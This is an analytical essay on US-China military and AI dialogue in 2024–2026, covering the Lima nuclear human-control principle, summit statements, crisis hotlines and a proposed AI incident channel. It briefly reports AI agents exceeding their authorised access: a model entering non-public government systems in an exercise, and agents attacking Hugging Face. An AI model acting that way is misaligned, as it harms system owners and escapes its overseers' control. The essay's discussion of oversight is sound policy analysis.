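In 2025, Reuters' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says* reported that the Pentagon was asking for more discussion with theater commanders and greater openness about China's nuclear buildup. Stephen Orlins, until recently president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, suggested in November 2026 that Paparo and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth might both visit China soon. A trip by Paparo would be the first by an American Pacific commander since 2015. Asked about the possible visits, Chen Xi said only that the two defense departments were coordinating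 on exchanges at various levels.

Hegseth had already been to Beijing once that year, accompanying Trump in May. According to Anadolu, no president had brought the Pentagon chief on a visit there since the 1970s. According to The Korea Times, Washington had spent months preparing separate trips by Hegseth and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, but neither had been reported by early December.

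### The record since 2020

The main meetings of the four channels were:

| Channel | Date and place | Heads of delegation | Stated topics | AI or uncrewed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy talks | January 2020, in person; September 2021, remote | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| Policy talks (17th) | January 8–9, 2024, Pentagon | Chase; Song Yanchao | Military relations, safe operations, South China Sea, Ukraine, North Korea, Taiwan | None in the US readout |
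| Maritime working group | April 2024, Honolulu | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| Regional commanders | September 9, 2024, by video | Paparo; Wu Yanan | Need for continued dialogue | None in the US account |
| Policy talks (18th) | September 14–15, 2024, Beijing | Chase; Ye Jiang | Military relations, next exchanges; on the US side also Taiwan, Russia, the Philippines, North Korea | None in either account |
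| Maritime working group | April 2025 | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| Maritime working group and annual meeting | November 18–20, 2025, Honolulu | Not given | Cases of encounters, compliance with the 2014 rules | None in either account |
| Policy talks (19th) | December 15–16, 2025, Washington | Smith; Ye Jiang | Wider communication, de-escalation | None in the US readout |
| Maritime working group | May 28–29, 2026, Hawaii | Not given | Compliance with the 2014 rules, safety measures | None in the Chinese account |
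| Regional commanders | August 31–September 2, 2026, Victoria | Paparo; Yang Zhibin | Open lines, safe conduct | None between the two men; on the wider conference's program |
| Crisis working group (4th) | November 2–3, 2026, Washington | Carras; Wang Wei | More channels, faster contact | None in either account |
| Maritime working group and annual meeting | November 18–20, 2026, Shanghai | Not given | Compliance with the 2014 rules, topics for 2027 | None in the Chinese account |

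The missing Middle East item from September 2024 is a reason not to read too much into any single readout that omits AI. Omissions across nearly three years are harder to explain by careless drafting. If the two militaries had made AI a standing topic, at least one of them would probably have wanted credit for it, particularly after their presidents discussed it in Lima. No readout would show a passing mention of AI over dinner.

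### How AI could come in through existing rules

The maritime meetings are probably the easiest place to start discussing AI, because officers there discuss particular encounters, and a growing share of those will involve uncrewed craft. They could treat a close pass between a destroyer and an uncrewed boat as one more "typical case" without naming AI on the agenda.

Suppose a Chinese uncrewed boat closes on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The destroyer's captain knows what the 2014 rules ask of him. He should keep his distance, call the other vessel and point no weapons at it. The boat's software may be able to keep its distance too, but someone has to answer the call. The two sides would need to agree on:

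- whether the 2014 rules apply to uncrewed craft at all;
- whom a captain should call, and on which frequency, when a boat has no crew;
- what the boat will do if it loses contact with its operators, for example stop, turn for home or carry on with its task;
- which officer accounts for the boat's behavior at the next review.

Officers could answer all of these questions without describing how the software works. The third answer would be especially useful to a captain, since a boat that has lost its link may look just like one whose operators are ignoring him.

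The first point matters in practice because the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew, and an uncrewed boat has neither on board. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines, near the American ship that operated it. The Pentagon said the drone had the legal protection of a government vessel. China's Defense Ministry said the crew had found an unidentified device and retrieved it for the safety of shipping. China returned the drone after five days. A shared reading of the 2014 rules would make such disputes less likely, or at least shorter.

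The PLA Navy objects to American reconnaissance near China's coast, and uncrewed craft are well suited to reconnaissance. Beijing therefore has a serious reason to hesitate over rules for meeting American surveillance drones safely, because agreeing to them could look like accepting that the drones may be there. But China could agree to such rules and still denounce the reconnaissance, as it has done with crewed spy planes.

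The ministries would not need a new agreement for any of this. They extended the 2014 rules once, with the annex on aircraft, and could add another annex on uncrewed craft. An agreed note in the record of a maritime meeting would be simpler and could be ready within a year, but it would carry less weight.

The two militaries could also address AI through advance notice of exercises. *U.S., Chinese military officials meet for defense policy coordination talks* (Liang, 2018) reports that when the policy talks met in Beijing in 2018, the delegations also held the annual meeting of a working group on notifying each other of major military activities. The accounts of the 2024 and 2025 rounds don't mention that group. If the group still exists or the two sides revive it, it would be a suitable place to take up Colin Kahl's proposal for notices of exercises with drone swarms. A notice could give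 the area and dates and say that many uncrewed craft will be moving together, so that the crew of a nearby ship doesn't mistake the swarm for an attack.

The crisis memorandum could do something similar for accidents by listing the kinds of event that call for an immediate message, including cases where an uncrewed system has acted without orders. This would add a line or two to a text that is not yet final, but the administration might be hard to persuade because it is already divided over the scope.

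None of these channels covers much of the AI used in headquarters. The maritime officers can discuss what a boat did, but not the software that advises a theater commander or filters warnings of a missile attack. Someone at the policy talks would have to schedule a separate exchange on that software, and the Chinese general there would want a mandate from above. That mandate may be coming. According to Global Times, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and if the plan mentions military AI, PLA officers could cite it. The maritime officers will probably meet sooner, in the spring of 2027, to discuss a list of topics that the PLA Navy has not published.

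## Leaders' statements on human control of nuclear weapons

PLA officers cite the two presidents' consensus as their reason for meeting Americans, so the presidents' published words on AI largely determine what the officers may discuss. Those words include only one sentence on AI and nuclear weapons, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office.

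According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". On military AI in general, they stressed the need to "consider carefully the potential risks" and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner".

China published its own summary of the meeting, which "echoed this point", according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), a Reuters report. The report doesn't quote the Chinese text, so it shows that both governments published the principle but not that their wording matches. A small difference could matter if, for example, one text required human control over the "use" of nuclear weapons and the other only over the "decision" to use them, because the first would also cover the technical steps that follow an order. Neither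 government is known to have complained that the other misreported the agreement, which makes the Lima principle better attested than anything else the two governments have agreed about military AI.

The American sentence does not mention artificial intelligence, although the sentences around it do. Read alone, it would also rule out an automatic launch system without AI, such as one built from 1960s relays. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, nevertheless presented it to reporters as a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine, and most later commentary has described it the same way.

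### From Woodside to Lima

Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, press reports suggested that they might pledge to limit AI in nuclear command and in autonomous weapons. They agreed only that experts would discuss AI. The experts met once, in Geneva, and probably did not discuss nuclear decisions, according to BusinessLIVE.

Beijing held back partly because it had long resisted talks about nuclear arms of any kind. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, while the United States had 1,770 deployed. A government building up from a smaller force has little reason to discuss limits. Officials from the two countries had briefly resumed nuclear talks, but these stalled, and a senior American official complained publicly about China's lack of response.

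Beijing might also have felt that Washington was coaxing it into a concession for nothing. In *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (The Diplomat, July 2024), the researchers Mathew Yeo and Hyeyoon Jeong pointed out that the United States had already promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, on its own and together with Britain and France in 2022. It was therefore offering China only what it was already doing. American limits on AI chips gave China a further reason to hold out for something in return. Yeo and Jeong thought a formal pact on the subject "highly implausible".

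Four months later, in Lima, China accepted the principle. The agreement was a line in two summit readouts and not a formal pact, so the forecast was not exactly wrong. But the argument behind the forecast implied that Beijing would want something in return, and there is no public sign that Washington gave it anything.

Sullivan didn't explain the change. At his briefing in Lima, a reporter asked whether Beijing's position had changed, since China had recently refused to sign a document from a conference in Seoul. The reporter described the document as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. According to the White House transcript, Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," and left further explanation to the Chinese.

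Beijing may have found it easier to agree on a single sentence with Washington, as an equal author, than to sign a longer text drafted by a conference. The timing also reduced the risk that agreeing would lead to further demands, because Biden was about to leave office and his officials had little time to make them. This is guesswork, and neither government has confirmed it.

Sullivan was more open about why the Americans chose this subject. He told reporters that "you need to start somewhere", with basic principles, and build from there. He called human control of nuclear use a "straightforward proposition". He was worried about the longer-term risk that two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI might prove unable to agree on anything in either field. He did not think anybody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI.

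### What the sentence covers

Deciding to use a nuclear weapon is only one step in the process of using it. The table lists the steps. It also includes conventional attacks because they can start a nuclear crisis.

| Step | What AI might do | Under the Lima sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Judge whether a sensor reading is a missile | Not mentioned |
| Planning and targeting | Draw up strike options and match weapons to targets | Not mentioned |
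| Advice | Recommend one option to the leader | Not mentioned |
| Decision to use | Order a launch | A human must keep control |
| Delegated authority | Launch under conditions the leader set in advance | Unclear |
| Carrying out the order | Transmit the order and release the weapon | Not mentioned |
| Conventional attack | Choose targets, possibly near nuclear forces | Not mentioned |

The Lima text was narrower than existing American policy. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, also required human involvement in the actions that inform and carry out a president's decision. The Americans may have sought broader wording and settled for the part China would accept, or they may have wanted to avoid committing themselves further in a text they shared with a rival.

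The sentence is hardest to interpret when a leader delegates the authority to launch. A leader might authorize a submarine captain to fire if an enemy destroys the capital. A person still decides, though not the leader, so this seems to satisfy the sentence. A leader might also give that authority to a computer, which would launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the government. A lawyer could argue that the leader made a human decision when switching the computer on. But the word "maintain" suggests that human control should last until the weapon is used, which is impossible if the leader is already dead and the computer decides. The text is ambiguous enough that a government that wanted such a system could argue it was allowed.

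At most, the vaguer sentence about prudent development covers conventional weapons. This leaves a gap, because software that selects targets for conventional missiles might pick a radar or command post that also serves the other side's nuclear forces. The state using the software would then give its rival a reason to consider using nuclear weapons, even while keeping full control of its own.

### When a person decides and machines supply everything else

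In a hypothetical case, a president wakes at 3:10 in the morning to a warning of attack. An AI system that combines satellite and radar data has reported with 96 percent confidence that eight missiles are heading for the capital, 14 minutes from impact. Another program has found the report consistent with recent intelligence, which a language model summarized. A planning tool lists three responses and recommends an immediate launch, because it calculates that the incoming missiles will destroy most of the country's own missiles on the ground. The president asks the duty general whether the attack is real. The general, looking at the same screen, says it appears to be. With six minutes left, the president orders a launch.

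On a literal reading, the Lima statement is satisfied because a person made the decision and could have refused. It does not require the president to have good information, or any that a person has checked.

It is much harder to say that the president controlled what happened, because the president could only accept or reject a description of events that nobody in the room could test. If the first system mistook reflected sunlight for rocket exhaust, the second program's agreement adds little, since it started from the first system's report. The 96 percent figure doesn't help either, because no developer has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train on, so it mostly measures how well the data match simulations.

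Yeo and Jeong describe a false alarm on September 26, 1983, when the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a fault and had the authority to act on that judgment, so he did not pass the alarm up to his superiors. He later explained that a real American attack would hardly begin with so few missiles, a consideration the warning computer did not take into account.

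The Diplomat's account also claims that the Soviet Union would have retaliated immediately if Petrov had reported an attack. That is too strong, since Soviet leaders would still have had to give the order. But much like the president in the example, they would have had to decide in a few minutes on the basis of a machine's report. The Lima sentence would have protected their role in the decision, but it would not have required a person to assess the warning before it reached them, as Petrov did.

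A defender of the statement could fairly object that leaders have relied on machines since the first warning radars. No president can see a missile over the Arctic unaided, and if relying on machine inputs were enough to break the promise, every nuclear power would have been in breach for decades. AI in the warning system therefore can't by itself violate the principle. Compliance depends on whether someone between the sensor and the leader can question the machine using knowledge that didn't come from it, as Petrov could but the general in the example could not.

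Human control also depends on having enough time to decide. Yeo and Jeong write that Israeli operators in Gaza had about 20 seconds to approve each strike proposed by Lavender, an AI targeting system, and often acted as a "rubber stamp". The Israeli military disputes such accounts of how it used the system. A president with six minutes to decide on nuclear use would have more time than those operators but far more to check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

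Two short additions to the Lima text would address most of the problems in the example. The governments could agree that a person must compare at least two independent sources before an attack warning reaches the leader, and that the leader must be told which parts of the briefing came from AI. These additions would not reveal how a warning system works, but neither side could check that the other was complying.

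Yeo and Jeong proposed negotiating the nuclear decision chain one step at a time, much as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University later did. In their example, the United States would promise full human control over its nuclear targeting, and China would promise a human role in the final decision. China made its promise at Lima, but the United States made none about targeting. If Washington now asks for rules on early warning, Beijing may well reply that the United States owes it a concession first.

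### How much the statement is worth

The United States Institute of Peace described Lima as the first time China had made such a statement. This was a real change for a government that avoided nuclear talks and had turned down a similar text that autumn. The statement also gave officials on both sides wording to start from. A PLA officer can safely repeat a sentence that Xi has approved, whereas discussing nuclear software in general would be risky.

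The statement carries more weight on the Chinese side than on the American one because Xi chairs the Central Military Commission and would almost certainly make any Chinese decision to use nuclear weapons himself. Xi remains in power, while Biden left office on January 20, 2025. When reporters asked whether Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said the incoming team had given no assurances.

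The case against the statement begins with the fact that it has no legal force and can't be verified. Inspectors can count missiles, at least in principle, but no inspection could show whether a person or a program would decide to use nuclear weapons in a war. Compliance can't be observed in peacetime either, so neither side can build a record that reassures the other. Lamberth and Scharre found that fear of retaliation in kind sustains arms control, but a government can't retaliate for a violation it doesn't detect, so that fear doesn't help here.

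Critics can also say that the sentence restates existing practice, and Sullivan partly agreed. He saw no imminent risk, the United States had already made the promise in 2022, and the word "maintain" implies that humans have control now. Neither government is known to have changed or cancelled any system because of the Lima statement.

Promising to continue an existing practice still makes some sense. Both armed forces want faster decisions, and the temptation to automate will grow as warning times shrink. A government can more easily give up a system it has no plans to build than one its generals say they need. An official in either government could also cite the statement later to argue against such a system.

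On balance, the objection that the Lima statement was only a restatement is right about its direct effect, which was probably close to zero. It does less damage to Sullivan's claim, since he called the sentence a beginning and explicitly declined to predict further steps. But neither government announced any talks on AI in nuclear operations in the two years after Lima, which weakens even that claim.

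### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The phrase "human control" appeared again in the accounts of these meetings, but it referred to something different than before.

| Occasion | Source of the wording | What humans are to control | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments' readouts | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Named |
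| Beijing, May 2026 | Separate American and Chinese texts | None known | None known in connection with AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | Xi's remarks at the White House | The development of AI | Named only in connection with Iran |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: Trump and Xi | Chinese account | AI in general | Not named |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: Trump and Xi | Bessent's television interview | Military decisions, or major operations | Not named |
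| Shenzhen, November 2026: Trump, Xi and Putin | Three-way declaration | Nothing | Named, without AI |

#### Beijing and Washington

In Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi used "strategic stability", a term from nuclear strategy, to describe the broader relationship between their countries. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reports that they wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Xi used nearly the same phrase the next day in the city's leadership compound, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In its narrower nuclear sense, strategic stability is a good reason to keep software away from launch decisions, because a country that fears a rival's automated launch system has an incentive to strike first. The White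 House passage instead goes on to cover Xi's return visit and the two countries' turns hosting summits.

The presidents discussed AI separately. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called their exchanges "constructive" and confirmed that the two governments would start a dialogue on governing the technology (South China Morning Post, 2026). Nothing published since suggests that Trump also took up CNAS's call that month for working-level talks on AI in nuclear operations.

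Xi used the phrase "human control" again at the White House in September. He said that the United States and China should ensure that AI's development is "always under human control and serves the well-being of the people", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

Xi's wording in Washington was similar to the Lima principle, but he called for humans to control the development of AI, not the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government can do either without the other. It could supervise every AI laboratory in the country and still let a program launch missiles, or keep the launch decision with its president while losing track of what its companies' models can do. Xi neither withdrew nor renewed the Lima principle.

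The September results were about communication. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* lists a channel for AI incidents and a planned memorandum on military crises. Nuclear weapons came up because both governments wanted Iran to keep its commitment not to develop them. Trump also told reporters he was "not looking to open it up", meaning American AI, because the United States was ahead. He is therefore unlikely to let officials describe warning software to Chinese officers, though he could still repeat a principle that requires no concession.

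#### Shenzhen: two accounts of one meeting

Trump sounded different by November. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, he said in Washington that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super". He did not say what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report.

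The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) again describes Xi as speaking about human control over AI in general, without mentioning nuclear weapons.

Bessent made a much broader claim about military decisions in the interview reported by The Straits Times, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A nuclear launch is a major military action, so if Bessent is right, the two presidents reaffirmed the substance of the Lima statement without mentioning it and extended it to large conventional operations.

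Bessent's version is broader than the Lima principle, which both governments published, but it rests on one official's television interview. Udinmwen (2026) noted on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how it would work. Even read generously, Bessent's version does not cover early warning, because an alarm is not a military action. The president who wakes at 3:10 would comply with both versions.

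#### The three-way declaration

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the same day, and the three issued a four-point declaration, which Global Times published in full. The first three points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI or human control.

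The leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin told reporters that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, called the line on nuclear war positive but asked for "action on disarmament diplomacy". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would stay in touch at the working level, which was the only sign of follow-up.

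The declaration omits human control, but it also omits the wars in Ukraine and Iran, so its drafters probably included only what all three leaders could accept without argument. The omission therefore does not show that the leaders considered human control and rejected it. Still, they missed an easy chance to bring Russia into a commitment on human control, since it was not a party to the Lima statement or to the US–UK–French commitment of 2022.

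The promised dialogue could take up the subject later. Trump has wanted three-way talks on cutting arsenals since his first term, and China has always refused because its own is much smaller. Risk reduction avoids that dispute. At Lima, Sullivan distinguished it from arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, and described it as the full range of practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. That would include a rule that a person must check a missile warning, or a promise not to let a computer launch on its own. According to Global Times, Xi called for crisis mechanisms to reduce misjudgments at the three-way meeting, though he did not connect them to AI.

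When Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, spoke in Washington in early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days. The Korea Times noted that it would be their fourth meeting of the year. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* places December's Group of 20 summit, where the two had earlier agreed to meet, in Miami. If the action plan they promised in Shenzhen repeated the Lima sentence, Trump would be committed to it for the first time in a text that China also accepts.

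## Crisis hotlines and the AI incident channel

Leaders can promise human control in advance, but once something has gone wrong, the two sides need a way to explain it to each other. A hotline helps only if someone notices the event and has the authority to call. The other side then has to answer, understand the message, believe it, and reach the people who can order forces to hold their fire.

### Three crises

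On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off the southern Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan with its crew of 24. Both governments soon knew about the collision, and the American ambassador, retired admiral Joseph Prueher, had ample authority to call. But American officials spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official who would talk. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, complained afterwards that the Chinese could be hard to get on the phone about very difficult issues.

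An early conversation might not have settled much. Leaders in Beijing depended on the PLA for their facts, and a second Chinese pilot said the American plane had swerved into his colleague's. The Americans said it had been flying straight. China released the crew after 11 days, when Washington wrote that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission. Washington accepted no blame for the collision, and each government could explain the letter to its public as it liked. The ambiguity helped because nobody was about to shoot, but it would be dangerous in a message meant to stop a counterattack.

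On February 4, 2023, a U.S. fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. According to the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately requested a secure call with Wei Fenghe, then China's defense minister, and Beijing declined. People often describe the call as unanswered, but a Chinese Defense Ministry spokesman explained the refusal days later, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had evidently received the request, so a better phone line would have made no difference.

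The military hotline between India and Pakistan worked better in May 2025, though not at first. It connects the two countries' directors general of military operations. After India struck targets in Pakistan on May 7, India's director, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, tried to explain the strikes to his counterpart. Ghai said that Pakistan brusquely turned him down and warned of a severe response. On the afternoon of May 10, the Pakistani director called him, and they agreed that both sides would stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time, less than an hour and a half later. Each country accused the other of violations that night, but the fighting died down and the two officers spoke again on May 12.

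The hotline may not have led to the decision to stop fighting. The United States was pressing both governments, and President Trump announced the ceasefire, although India denies that he mediated it. But once both governments wanted to stop, two officers who could pass orders to their forces quickly agreed on when the ceasefire would start. The same line had achieved nothing three days earlier, when Pakistan still intended to retaliate.

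### The defense telephone link of 2008

The United States and China signed an agreement in February 2008 to set up a direct telephone link between their defense ministries. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April, to his counterpart Liang Guanglie. In 2015, the two ministries added an annex on using the link to notify each other of a military crisis. They had the link and a written procedure for using it years before the Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

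The weakest point of the AI incident channel is probably the person at the Chinese end. China's defense minister would have to take an American warning to the Central Military Commission before anyone could act on it. A duty officer is even less likely to reply without instructions. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for Asia, said that the few times Washington had used a hotline to Beijing, it had rung in an empty room for hours. He did not say which line he meant.

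The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 carries written messages between leaders, while deconfliction lines, such as the one American and Russian forces used in Syria, connect officers who already operate near each other. The 2008 link operates at a level between these two and serves neither purpose well. It is too far up the chain of command to help a captain who needs an answer in minutes, and the Chinese minister lacks the authority to decide what China will do.

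### How the AI dialogue began

The new AI channel comes from a different part of government. A Fudan University commentary (2026) credits Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. Beijing then confirmed that China and the United States would hold formal talks. At that stage, both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). This was a convenient place to start because neither government had to accuse the other.

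The first talks took place in New York on September 20, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which has one sentence on AI. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent and He left US chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately accept the proposal.

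Four days later, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism and said follow-up would continue there too, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The reference to the mechanism matters because officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024. The ministry also named He and Bessent as the two leads, according to a state television report carried by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026).

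The presidents approved both the dialogue and the incident channel during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. The governments published separate but closely matching texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the same two arrangements but calls the technology AI and puts the next round in November. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House text does not define an incident. The published Chinese wording doesn't either.

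The difference in terms could affect which accidents officials report. The White House appears to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. But unlike the Chinese wording, the term could let an American official avoid reporting an accident with a simple image-recognition program by saying that nobody would call such a program super intelligent.

Both governments also limited their expectations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results might already be near the limit of what the relationship allowed, because China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up. He still saw the talks as a useful confidence-building measure, according to VOA.

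### Bessent's description and the missing meeting

In New York on November 10, Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that it should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said officials would also discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. The channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. China's public summary did not list these subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They are therefore American expectations and not yet an agreed agenda.

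It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. EconoTimes reported on November 17 that the governments had not announced a separate date. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that they had confirmed a meeting for November 27, but named no official as the source for the date. It also reported that their teams were settling the agenda and participants through the trade mechanism, partly online. Neither government is known to have announced afterwards that the meeting took place.

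Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, with Bessent present, and China pledged more cooperation on it in its readout, according to The Straits Times. Officials could count that conversation as the promised exchange, but two presidents at a summit are unlikely to have compared methods for testing models, which is what Bessent had described.

Nobody has said publicly who runs the incident channel. Sputnik quoted Bessent in November as saying the two countries were still establishing it, so it may not have had staff yet. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that the technical staff could work at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. Since Bessent and He lead the dialogue, the staff could also work in their offices.

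There is no sign that either military has a role in the AI channel. The Pentagon and the PLA were preparing their crisis memorandum separately, and neither publicly mentioned the channel after their working group met in November. A serving officer may still have advised Bessent's team.

One advantage of giving the subject to trade officials is that Bessent and He already negotiate regularly and have access to the two presidents. The disadvantage is that they also handle the dispute over tariffs and chips, so if the trade truce collapsed, the teams responsible for AI warnings would also be managing the retaliation. On November 16, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centers. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and the truce needs an extension by January 10, 2027, according to The Straits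 Times.

### What the two sides still have to define

**Which incidents count?** Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Experts who spoke to VOA gave different answers. Triolo thinks the likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

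A case from Australia shows how much these tests differ. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient records, according to EconoTimes. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's test would have required a call to Beijing, while Chan's probably would not have. Triolo's test is safer for this purpose, because a government that discovers an intruder has to decide how to respond before it knows the extent of the harm.

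Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, includes deliberate attacks using AI as well as research accidents. No government will report an attack it ordered, but it could warn that criminals were using a model from its country, or ask about an attack on its own networks. Bessent's phrase about each side's own models is hard to apply here, since anyone can download some Chinese models and run them abroad. He complained after Shenzhen that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. Beijing could reasonably reply that it had no way of knowing about the attacks.

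The deadline for a government's first message should run from the moment it learns of the incident. "Promptly" is too vague, and a strict deadline counted from the event would be impossible to keep. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026, but the company did not discover until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. An hour would be reasonable if the sender may leave the cause blank and promise an update, since waiting for a complete explanation would defeat the purpose of the call.

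The sender needs to tell the receiver what the system did, whether it is still active and how to block it. It doesn't need to share the model's code or how the company trained it. Even so, a useful warning may reveal a security hole or show how good the sender's best model is at hacking. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree not to publish each other's warnings or use them as evidence for sanctions, though either side could break that promise.

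Triolo argues that both countries first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents to the government. The United States has only part of such a system. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Neither deadline is short enough for Bessent to reassure Beijing the same evening, and the state office is not required to notify the Treasury.

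A federal rule could close this gap, but Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. Beijing can more easily order a company to report, although a Chinese company may still prefer to hide an embarrassing fault. Reports from military laboratories are harder for both governments to get, because an officer who knows of a fault in a secret weapon may not be allowed to tell the civilians who run the channel.

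### A hypothetical accident at sea

In this invented case, the US Navy is running a live-fire exercise at night in the Philippine Sea. One of its uncrewed boats is allowed to fire at a towed target without human approval. A Chinese supply ship enters the area, and at 02:14 the boat's software classifies it as the target. The boat fires a small missile, which damages the ship's deck and injures three sailors.

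The officers running the exercise see the launch but take nine minutes to notice that the target is undamaged. By then, the Chinese captain has reported an attack to his theater command. The American officers have no line to Beijing, so their report goes up to Indo-Pacific Command and on to the Pentagon, where somebody has to choose a channel. The Pentagon should probably call on the defense link and send a copy of the message through the AI channel, because the person who answers the AI channel may be an economic official who has never spoken to a theater commander.

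Qi Haotian's proposed template would supply the basic fields, but a message about an accident between warships also needs to tell the other side what it will see next:

| Field | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Number, time, sender | Message 1; 02:51; Pentagon duty officer, on the secretary's authority |
| Event | At 02:14 a US uncrewed boat fired one missile and hit a Chinese supply ship; position attached |
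| Orders | Nobody ordered an attack on your ship |
| Cause | Not yet known; the boat may have mistaken your ship for a practice target; we cannot rule out outside interference |
| Danger now | We locked this boat's weapons at 02:25, and those of four other boats with the same software |
| What you will see | All five boats will turn east at 03:00 with their lights on |
| Help | A US ship with a doctor is 40 minutes away and will approach only if you ask |
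| Request | Confirm receipt and pass this to your commander at the scene |
| Next message | By 04:00, even if we have nothing new |

The draft avoids saying "it was the software" because nobody can be sure of that after 37 minutes. If engineers later found that a hacker had caused the shot, Beijing would have a reason to distrust every message that followed.

Beijing also has little reason to believe the sentence, since a government that had ordered the attack would be just as likely to write it. Suppose Chinese officials start with a 20 percent suspicion that the attack was deliberate. They assume Washington would always send this message after an accident, and would send it nine times in ten after a deliberate attack. The message then lowers their suspicion only to about 18 percent:

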